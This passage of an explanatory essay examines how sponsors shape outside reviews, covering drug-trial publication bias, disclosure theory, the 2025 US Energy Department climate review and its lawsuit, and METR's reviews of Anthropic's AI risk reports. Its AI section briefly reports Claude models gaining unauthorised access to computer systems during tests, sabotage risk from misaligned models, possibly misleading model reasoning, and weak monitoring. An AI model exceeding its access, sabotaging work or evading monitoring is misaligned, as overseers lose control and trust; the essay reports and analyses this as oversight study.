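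Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published an update under the same title, covering 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs on a slightly different count. Six were not published at all. The other two appeared in a single paper, which pooled their data, departed from the original plan for handling patients who had dropped out, and reported a positive result. The paper did not mention the two separate failures in its abstract and disclosed them only on the fifth page of its results section.

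Reporting had therefore improved, although four drugs are a small sample. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and the two newest drugs showed no sign of selective reporting. Medical journals had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law required it for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part, but lawsuits and bad publicity may have had a similar effect.

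These percentages do not apply to red teams. Turner could not tell from his first study whether companies had held back the negative trials or journals had rejected them, whereas a red team's sponsor can often publish a report on its own website without needing a journal to accept it. Softened results are also easier to detect in drug trials, because researchers name the main outcome before they start. A red team may report thirty findings of unequal importance, and few outsiders could tell that the sponsor had moved the worst one to an appendix.

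### Why silence should count as bad news

Hiding a report would gain a sponsor nothing if readers assumed that every missing report was a bad one. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that readers should assume this, and that sponsors would then publish almost everything. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell that something is missing, they assume the worst, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

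Economists call the argument "unravelling", and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains it using the example of firms that disclose one after another, starting with the one with the best news. The same argument applies to reviews. Suppose a review scores a plan from 1 to 5, each score is equally likely, and everyone knows the sponsor has the report. The sponsor can publish the score or stay silent but cannot alter it, and it wants readers to think as well of the plan as possible.

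1. If every sponsor stayed silent, readers would expect the average score of 3. A sponsor with a 4 or a 5 would do better to publish.
2. Readers would then realise that a silent sponsor had a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A sponsor with a 3 would now publish too.
3. Silence would then mean a 1 or a 2, which average 1.5, so a sponsor with a 2 would publish.
4. Only sponsors with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, and readers would take silence to mean a 1.

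This result requires no law or contract, but readers must know that the report exists, trust that the published score is genuine, and follow the reasoning through.

### When outsiders do not know whether a report exists

The argument fails if a silent sponsor might have nothing to publish. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) showed this for company managers. If investors are unsure whether a manager has private information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

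Suppose that only half of 100 sponsors ordered a review, and that outsiders cannot tell which half. Fifty sponsors have no report, and their plans would score 3 on average. The other fifty have reports, ten with each score. If those with a 3, 4 or 5 publish, 70 sponsors are silent, and the average score of their plans is

(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.6.

A sponsor with a 2 therefore does better to stay silent, while one with a 3 does better to publish, so the unravelling stops there. The sponsor with the worst possible score now looks only slightly below average.

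| Chance that a sponsor has a report | Scores that sponsors withhold | Readers' estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1 and 2 | 2.9 |

Even though readers in this example reason perfectly, they cannot penalise sponsors who hide bad reports without also penalising those who have nothing to hide. The same problem often arises with red teams, because most organisations have no duty to disclose that they commissioned one.

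A sponsor should therefore announce a review before anyone knows its result. This raises the chance in the first column to 100%, and readers can again take silence after the expected date as a sign of a bad result. Announcing the review afterwards does not help, because a sponsor with a bad report would not do so. The sponsor also has to announce every review it orders, and state the question, the reviewers and the expected date. Otherwise it could announce "an independent review", order five, and publish the most favourable. The FDA's files were useful to Turner because the agency receives each protocol before the trial begins, so a company cannot later hide the trial or switch its main outcome.

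Even a public announcement may not be enough, because people are less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the idea with a simple laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players on the other side were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The public rarely gets such feedback about a missing report, since people may never find out what was in it.

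### Agreeing to publish before the results are known

Some scientific journals review the plan of a study and agree to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. Such a paper is called a "registered report". In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

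O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and also found that the registered reports supported fewer hypotheses. Neither comparison proves that the early commitment caused the whole difference. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, and the journal's early review may improve the methods. Psychologists who post their plans in advance without a journal's promise to publish have not consistently reported fewer positive results.

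A sponsor can make the equivalent commitment by promising, in its contract with a red team, to publish the main findings whatever they are. The 52-point gap can't tell us how much difference this would make, partly because journals and researchers prefer positive results, while a company that wants to launch a product prefers a review that finds no problems.

### Legitimate reasons to withhold findings

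Sponsors sometimes have good reasons not to publish. A report that explains how testers got a weapon past airport security could help a real attacker, at least until the airport fixes the weakness. A review of a company's software may contain trade secrets, and employees who spoke to the reviewers in confidence have a claim to privacy.

Dye's paper offers a starting point for telling these reasons apart from the protection of reputation. It separates information whose release could change a company's future earnings from information whose release would change only its share price. This distinction does not quite fit red teams, because bad news about safety can reduce earnings by driving away customers. It is more useful to ask how publishing a passage would cause harm. The sponsor has a reason to remove a passage that an attacker or a competitor could use, but it is protecting its reputation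 if the only harm is that customers, voters or regulators would think less of it.

Where the cuts fall in a report can help show whether they were made for privacy. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, a re-analysis of trials of two antipsychotic drugs, grades the redactions in 35 company reports. In three reports the company had removed only details such as patient numbers and investigators' names, and in 29 it had removed accounts of individual patients from the appendix. Privacy can explain both kinds of redaction. The last three reports were missing pages from the main text or some of the outcome data, which is much harder to justify on privacy grounds.

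Half of the 34 Danish protocols for commercial drug trials had redactions, compared with two of the 36 for non-commercial trials, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*. Companies have more trade secrets than universities, so some difference is to be expected. More worryingly, the redactions were most common in the sections on patient outcomes, side effects and the sponsor's access to incoming data, where earlier research had found serious problems with published trials. Peter Gøtzsche, who led the work and has long criticised the industry, said his team could find no legitimate reason for the redactions.

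Readers can also apply the opposite-finding test to a redaction, asking whether the sponsor would have removed the same kind of detail from a favourable report. A company that describes the attacks its system resisted, but not the ones that succeeded, may be hiding its failures, but it may also be keeping a working method from criminals. It can usually still publish how many attacks succeeded, how serious they were and whether it has fixed the weaknesses, because these details wouldn't help anyone repeat the attacks.

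## The US climate review of 2025: one sponsor holding every control

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, commissioned five outsiders to write a critical review of climate science. He picked the members, gave them a subject tied to a pending regulation, negotiated their deadline and published their report on the day the regulation was ready. The public can rarely see a sponsor do all this, but two advocacy groups sued, the government had to hand over emails, and one of the groups, the Environmental Defense Fund, put them online.

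The regulation concerned the Endangerment Finding, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Federal limits on emissions from cars and trucks rest on it. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a review of whether the finding was still lawful and applicable. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the finding.

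The idea of a red team for climate science predated Wright's group. The two groups' *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (2025), which opened the lawsuit, says that in 2017 the head of the EPA proposed a contest between critics of mainstream climate science and its defenders. The Heartland Institute, which often disputes the mainstream view, sent the agency a list of critics that included four of the five people Wright later chose. One of them, the physicist Steven Koonin, was reportedly one of the main people behind another attempt in 2019. Neither contest took place. Both plans included a blue team to answer the critics, but Wright's group had none.

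### Choosing the five

Wright asked Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, to assemble the group, but phoned the members himself. They were Koonin, a former chief scientist of the oil company BP; John Christy and Roy Spencer, climate scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville; Judith Curry, a climate scientist who runs a forecasting company; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. Spencer recalled that when Wright asked him to suggest authors, the other four were already on Wright's list.

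All five members had publicly questioned the consensus that climate change is a grave threat. Even if half of all qualified experts had shared their doubts, the chance that five picked at random would all share them would have been only about 3%.

The emails show how much Wright wanted these particular people. The White House resisted giving McKitrick a contract because he was a foreigner, but gave way after a call from Wright. A vetting problem delayed Curry by about a week, and Fisher told the others that Wright wanted all of them to contribute.

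### A question tied to a pending rule

On April 18 Fisher told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment decision. He understood that the result would support a new rule on vehicle emissions. Because the EPA's team had asked for the document to carry the Energy Department's name, Fisher concluded that its true audience was Wright, who wanted "nothing but science". But Fisher had also sent the members the passages of the Clean Air Act that mattered most to the rule, and suggested that benefits such as faster plant growth were within scope.

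The authors had no written mandate. McKitrick complained on April 19 that nobody had clearly explained what the department wanted, and Curry asked for a formal statement of the task. They relied instead on what they knew of the purpose. Spencer proposed keeping to "our strongest arguments" because time was short. He hoped to raise enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the 2009 reasoning into question, and conceded that his side would lose if a vote or a count of published papers settled the argument. Koonin, by contrast, repeatedly urged his colleagues to leave legal judgments to lawyers.

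The legal purpose shaped the content too. A short chapter on American vehicles stated that eliminating all emissions from cars and light trucks would cut the global total by less than 3%. McKitrick liked the chapter's brevity because he thought it "emphasises the message". The arithmetic is sound, but dividing the total into small enough parts can make almost any source of emissions look negligible.

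By May the group wanted to be less closely associated with the rule. McKitrick was reluctant to mention the finding in the title because, according to the introduction, the group had no part in the EPA's process. Fisher had already suggested acknowledging that the work was meant to inform that process.

The members helped to write their own terms of reference for their second assignment, a critique of the government's latest National Climate Assessment. According to further emails from the Environmental Defense Fund, McKitrick drafted a letter for Wright to send them, with questions that he thought a cabinet official could defend asking and the group could answer quickly. Koonin objected that two of the questions were outside the group's expertise, and McKitrick replaced them with a request for recommendations. Fisher told E&E News (*DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show*)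 that he had hoped the first report would be useful to Wright and to whoever ran the next assessment.

### Seven weeks of writing and nine of waiting

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | Fisher starts the group's correspondence; the first deadline is April 30 |
| April 24 | Wright obtains a new deadline of May 28 |
| May 27 | The authors finish their report, which then goes to the EPA |
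| July 1 | The EPA circulates its draft proposal to other agencies |
| July 19 | Fisher sends the report to internal reviewers |
| July 29 | The Energy Department publishes the report, and the EPA its proposal |
| September 2 | Public comment on the report closes |
| September 3 | Wright dissolves the group |

The first deadline gave the authors less than three weeks. Fisher called it impossible, and he and McKitrick took the problem to Wright, who got them four more weeks. They still had less than seven weeks to cover everything from cloud physics to farm yields, so they relied heavily on material they had already written.

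The report was published nine weeks after it was completed, longer than it had taken to write, although the authors kept correcting it during that time. On May 23 four of the five asked for an early release, and Curry warned that the report might otherwise look politicised. Fisher agreed to argue for an early release but expected that to be difficult. Curry later said that the department had delayed publication to coincide with the EPA's proposal.

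### A weekend for the reviewers

Those nine weeks left time for an outside review. In July Koonin suggested one by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. Fisher liked the idea, and Curry agreed at first. McKitrick objected that the Academies had never treated climate change fairly. He accused them of rewriting the terms of reference in an earlier inquiry to protect a scientist he had criticised, and predicted that their president would choose a headline first and then shape the report to fit it. Curry then changed her mind.

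Fisher instead asked eight people inside the department's network, five at national laboratories and three in its Office of Science. He sent them the report on a Saturday and wanted comments by the end of Monday. He had been willing to include people who were "sure to hate the report", but the authors kept the final say. After reading one review, he guessed the authors would reject most of the comments, and he described their replies as an "opening salvo" in a long debate. The authors had a nearly final version by Wednesday.

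Fisher corrected one misleading line in the preface, which thanked "anonymous peer reviewers". He asked the authors to say that the reviewers came from the department and its laboratories. The preface also stated that the government had exercised no editorial oversight, and the emails largely support this. Wright read drafts and could comment, but Fisher promised not to alter the substance and defended the authors' control of the text.

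### Secrecy and private email

The public learned of the group on July 29, the day its report came out. In June Seth Cohen, who worked on the project at the department, had stressed "the importance of our silence and restraint". In early July, when a New York Times reporter asked Christy about his role, he described himself as an unpaid person available if the department needed him. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not object to the choice of members while Wright could still change it.

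NOTUS, a news outlet, found that at least three of the department's political appointees had used personal email for the project. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF Calls on Energy Secretary, National Archives to Ensure Proper Preservation* explains that officials may do this only if they copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. Fisher, who wrote mostly from a private account, warned the authors in July that outsiders could easily obtain messages sent to his official account.

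In August Koonin advised his co-authors to keep their emails among themselves, except on matters that directly involved the department, because messages to government addresses were open to public records requests. He added that he did not think they had written anything improper. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) treated the advice as evidence of intent to evade transparency laws. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026) filed a second lawsuit in March over the preservation of the appointees' emails.

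### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it feared that outside advisers could sway officials without public scrutiny. The Act covers most groups that a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, and a court has also applied it to the US commission on artificial intelligence. Its main requirements limit three of the four controls:

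- On membership, the agency must make the committee "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented.
- On the conduct of the work, the agency must make sure that neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest improperly influences the advice.
- On release, the committee needs a public charter before it first meets. It must announce its meetings at least 15 days ahead, open them to the public with few exceptions, keep minutes and make its records available.

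The Act requires the charter to state the committee's objectives and scope, but it does little to stop the agency from choosing a narrow or loaded question.

Besides the CIA's committees, the Act exempts groups made up entirely of regular federal employees. It also exempts groups that meet to exchange facts or information with a federal official, and the government relied on this exemption in court.

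### What the court decided

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025. On September 17 Judge William Young rejected the government's argument. He ruled that receiving one round of feedback on an independent report was not an exchange of information, and that the report gave advice on climate policy. He wrote that calling it a mere literature review "borders on sophistry" (Environmental Defense Fund, *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt*, 2025).

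However, Young refused to order the immediate release of the group's records. The plaintiffs wanted to use them in their comments on the EPA's proposal, but he did not consider having to comment without them an irreparable injury. A government shutdown then halted the case in October. The records came out too late for the plaintiffs to use in those comments.

*Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* (Clark, 2025) reports that in December a Justice Department lawyer told Young, "We are not contesting the merits" of the case against the Energy Department. Young gave the department two weeks to produce the records, and in January he ordered it to name the federal employees who had reviewed the report.

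In his final judgment on January 30, 2026, Young declared that the group had been subject to the Act, as Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports. He treated the violations as established because the government no longer disputed them, according to *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*. He therefore did not need to weigh evidence on whether the five members were balanced.

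The remedy was modest. According to the Climate Litigation Database's record of the case, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025), Young considered the release of the documents enough to repair the harm done by withholding them. The plaintiffs had also asked him to set aside actions that made use of the group, but the judgment did not withdraw the report or bar anyone from citing it. The database listed no appeal as of October 2026.

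Young also dismissed the EPA from the case, finding "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. A few days earlier, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat had called the emails indisputable proof of collusion between the EPA and the group. The emails show that the EPA waited for the report and wanted another department's name on it, but Young had to decide only whether the EPA had violated the Act, not whether the cooperation was proper.

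### What happened to the rule

The EPA's July proposal cited the report 22 times and said the agency had relied on it. In February 2026 the agency finalized its repeal of the Endangerment Finding and said it had not relied on the report. Environmental Defense Fund's *Records of Trump Administration’s Illegal “Climate Working Group” Available Online* disputes that the agency dealt properly with the science, and notes that both plaintiffs have joined a coalition suing to overturn the repeal.

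The agency evidently did not need the report to reach its decision. In April 2025, McKitrick had sent the group an essay arguing that the administration could attack the finding on legal grounds alone. Fisher replied that the plan was to argue both the law and the science. The public therefore used the comment period to respond to a scientific case that the agency later said it had not used.

### Was the report right?

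Neither the breach of the Act nor the authors' known opinions show that the report was wrong.

Wright argued that neglected views deserved a hearing. In the report's foreword he wrote that media coverage often distorts climate science and that he had wanted "clarity and balance". When he dissolved the group, he told its members that their purpose had been to stimulate debate and that the result had exceeded his expectations, according to NPR's *Trump's Energy Department disbands group that sowed doubt about climate change*. McKitrick suggested telling critics that the report was a draft open to comment from anyone, and that the comments and replies would be public.

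Some of the authors' points had mainstream support. An early draft quoted a 2020 article in Nature by Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, who objected that many researchers had presented an unlikely worst case for emissions as "business as usual". An official assessment that repeats this mistake deserves criticism, regardless of who the critic is.

But the wider scientific response was severe. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University coordinated a joint rebuttal by more than 85 scientists. Several researchers complained that the report misrepresented their own papers. One of them, Ben Santer, sits on the board of the Union of Concerned Scientists, but anyone can check his complaint by comparing the report with his paper. The National Academies published their own assessment on the day of Young's first ruling and concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. McKitrick had predicted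 a hostile verdict from the Academies, so he was unlikely to accept this one. The detailed rebuttals are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on an institution's reputation. Together they make a strong case that the report's reassuring message was wrong, though some of its criticisms were fair.

The way Wright ran the review also weakens his appeal to debate. The group he chose worked for more than three months before its opponents knew it existed, and the public then had 32 days to comment. Curry had expected to spend considerable time replying, but Wright dissolved the group the day after comments closed. Some members said they were carrying on, though they no longer had an official role. Dessler doubted that such a debate was useful at all, because arguments that ignore decades of evidence can distract from better research.

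### Which controls mattered most

Membership probably affected the findings most. The authors agreed on the main points before they had a clear assignment, and none of them was likely to defend the 2009 finding. The Academies examined much the same question that summer with different people and reached the opposite conclusion. They also used different procedures, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the question alone did not determine the answer.

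The sponsor's choice of question was its second most important control. It explains why the report dealt with American vehicles and the benefits of carbon dioxide, and why it was so useful to the EPA. The way the work was carried out ranks third. More time and a real outside review might have caught misread papers and softened some claims, but the authors had held their views for years and could overrule any reviewer.

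Control of release affected the findings least, because Wright published the whole report and the delay did not change its conclusions. It affected the public argument more, since critics had to answer the report and the proposed rule at the same time.

The arrangement fails the opposite-finding test. To conclude that the danger had grown since 2009, the five authors would have had to reverse their published positions in seven weeks, with no colleague to argue the other side. Two features did leave room for that conclusion: the authors controlled the text, and Fisher told them in April that Wright would go ahead with the full report even if the EPA declined to use it. Wright risked little by offering this freedom, because he knew what the authors thought.

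In April, Curry had proposed a better arrangement, at least for the review. She suggested that Democrats and Republicans on the House Science Committee each recommend half of the reviewers, and that the department choose a balanced group from those names. Such a panel could have reached the opposite finding and, with a right to publish its comments, made that finding public.

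## Outside reviews of AI companies' safety policies and risk reports

Outside reviews of AI companies are easier to examine than the climate review because the best-known reviewer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), usually publishes the terms it worked under. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

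### What outsiders review, and who decides

An AI company's safety framework is a policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and states what the company will do when a model reaches one. In a risk report, the company says how much danger it thinks particular models pose and explains why, and a reviewer can check its reasoning. External evaluators also test new models directly, often shortly before release, by measuring how well they do on difficult tasks.

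Some rules now require outside evaluation in certain cases, but the company usually decides whether a review happens. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first of the company's risk reports that METR reviewed, as practice for duties that Anthropic's own policy might later impose. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) announced plans to work with METR on an independent review, so Anthropic had decided both that there should be a review and who should do it.

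### The claims under review

Anthropic wrote the claims that METR checked. The first two reports covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself because it is "misaligned" (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Later reports also covered the danger that AI could automate scientific research, including AI research.

| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | Non-public material METR used | Anthropic's power over METR's text | METR's verdict |
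|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, interviews | Review before publication; no changes | Agrees that the risk is low |
| March 2026 | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto; one passage reworded | Agrees, but finds several supporting claims weak |
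| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Supplement with survey questions and monitoring results | Veto; nothing removed | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026 | Internal version of the risk report only | Veto; minor wording changes | Agrees as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
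| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research was low for models of July 15 | Private report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Agrees, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

Anthropic excluded politically biased content and help for novices making biological weapons from the scope of its first sabotage risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The report listed nine routes by which sabotage might lead to catastrophe. The next report listed eight, omitting the earlier entry on leaks that sabotage the developer. METR accepted both lists as sufficient to judge the overall risk of sabotage.

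METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) challenged the report's scope. It objected that Anthropic had dropped a condition that was in the first report, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale. METR thought that without this condition, the case that Claude would not sabotage other developers' research could become much weaker for future models.

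METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of full automation as the test for risk. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before that point, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. METR could make this objection because Anthropic had asked it to assess the whole argument, not just whether one sentence was true.

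By the time METR finished that review, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the claim did not cover. Readers could therefore learn little from the verdict on Opus 4.6 about the company's most advanced model.

Anthropic also sets the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its policy. METR can dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold that Anthropic has set, as it did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

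### How METR gathered its evidence

The first review took ten weeks, from August 20 to October 28, 2025. Anthropic had picked METR as the reviewer. A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts, so METR was reviewing a document that some of its own staff had helped shape. At first Anthropic shared material only with a small team inside METR.

Besides reading what Anthropic sent, METR listed the assumptions its judgment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each. It had used a similar list with OpenAI. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in ways that might make its written reasoning misleading. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its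 report.

That exchange is good evidence that the review was real, but it also shows how much METR relied on Anthropic to investigate itself. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

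One interview is a weak check. If one employee in five knew enough to notice a misleading answer, interviewing one employee at random would expose it 20% of the time, and interviewing ten would expose it 89% of the time. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues, though they aren't necessarily more loyal, since an employee with a complaint has a reason to come forward.

The review of March 2026 was faster. Anthropic sent its report on February 11, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later and submitted the final text to Anthropic on March 4. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so the review could not have informed the decision to release it. The timing did give METR some evidence that was outside Anthropic's control. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

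### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic had a harder time showing that Opus 4.6 could not replace its researchers, because the model already scored near the top of most of the tests for this ability. It relied mainly on a survey of sixteen of its employees, who said whether the model could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

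In March, METR accepted that all five survey respondents had changed their answers, although it suggested that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. METR returned to the claim in its next review, from March 6 to April 27, when it could see the survey questions and a summary of the follow-ups. It needed this additional access to discover that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. METR (2026) therefore objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

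The survey also shows how a company can influence an internal inquiry before outside reviewers get involved. According to METR, employees learned from the title and opening lines that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a danger level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 49% gave the same answer as someone who put it at zero. METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately. In a trial it had run in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

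Following up on surprising answers is sensible, but Anthropic did so only when employees said the model met the threshold. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think a model meets a threshold, and one in ten of each group misreads the question. There will be 26 "yes" answers, 18 of them correct and eight mistaken. If the company rechecks only those 26 and everyone answers honestly, the count falls to 18, because the two employees who wrongly answered "no" are never asked again. The corrected count is closer to the true figure of 20, but it errs towards reassurance. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though it had read only summaries of the conversations.

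METR's verdict was the harshest of the first three. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's original report on the evidence in that report alone. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Readers who saw only the table of grades could have missed how serious METR's criticism was. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the main conclusion. An argument can therefore fail to support its conclusion and still have no critical issues, if METR believes the conclusion for other reasons.

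### Redactions, and evidence that was never in the report

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from its own report, using four criteria:

- the nature and extent of the cuts
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them
- whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's
- whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

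METR found the cuts fairly small and, on balance, justified. The cuts covered technical details that could help competitors, such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR also confirmed that the public version marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could tell which passages were complete. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of one kind of redacted information that had affected METR's assessment.

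The report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought all five removed material that would do Anthropic some harm if published and wouldn't tell the public much about the risk. It had small complaints about the labels, and thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

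The May review had no redactions to grade. The report rested largely on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, but Anthropic had published only summaries of these, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. Evidence that never entered the document is harder for readers to question than a blacked-out line, because nothing marks where it was left out. The miscounted answer was in this unpublished evidence, so grading redactions would not have exposed it.

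### What changed between drafts

Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's drafts, and METR then removed some of its criticisms. In the 2025 review, the number of listed issues fell from 23 to 12, including some new ones, and the number that METR considered significant fell from six to three. A useful review should lead the company to improve its argument, as this one did. But the final text did not list the criticisms that METR had dropped, so readers couldn't judge how good the original report had been.

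METR handled this better in 2026, when it published two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, one of the version it first received and one of the revision. The second review listed the eight issues that METR had removed, two of them significant, and another that Anthropic had already resolved in private. METR (2026) recommended the first review because it covered Anthropic's original report. METR did the same in May, when it removed two issues because it expected Anthropic to correct its text.

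A related problem arises when a company answers a reviewer's criticisms privately. In March, METR dropped or downgraded several criticisms after Anthropic sent it information that was not in the report. METR marked where it had done so, but readers have to trust that the information was good enough. The information did not always help Anthropic. In one case Anthropic admitted that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to do suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

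### The right to block a review

Until October 2026, Anthropic could prevent METR from publishing. In 2025 the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check METR's text only for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. The reviews of March and May 2026 disclosed that Anthropic had a general veto, which METR hoped to replace with a right to redact. Anthropic obtained only one cut, in March, when METR reworded a minor point that revealed too much about how the company had changed its training. METR said the missing information did not support any of its main conclusions.

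These arrangements only partly pass the opposite-finding test. METR could have reached the opposite conclusion, and nearly did in May, but Anthropic could have kept that conclusion from the public. In both spring reviews, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. An announcement would have given Anthropic more reason not to veto publication, since silence would then have looked bad.

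METR tried different terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined the risk from AI agents inside the four companies between February 16 and March 16, 2026. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide findings in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could therefore have published bad news about the industry, but each company had chosen to take part, and METR cautioned that it had not designed the exercise to hold companies firmly to account.

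The review that METR published on October 20, 2026 still came under the old rules. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

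The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of monitoring failures can help someone evade the monitoring. But unlike the redactions of 2025 and early 2026, these cuts made the company's safeguards look better than they were. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered the mistake without METR.

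### Closer access and heavier redaction

Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced new terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. Sizov's Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but kept the right to demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

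After receiving this kind of high access, METR published its fifth review and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The second document measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

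That reason is plausible, and if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous, it concerns safety as well as profit. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers most need to see evidence when experts could interpret it in different ways. METR did what it could by publishing a table showing which important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss.

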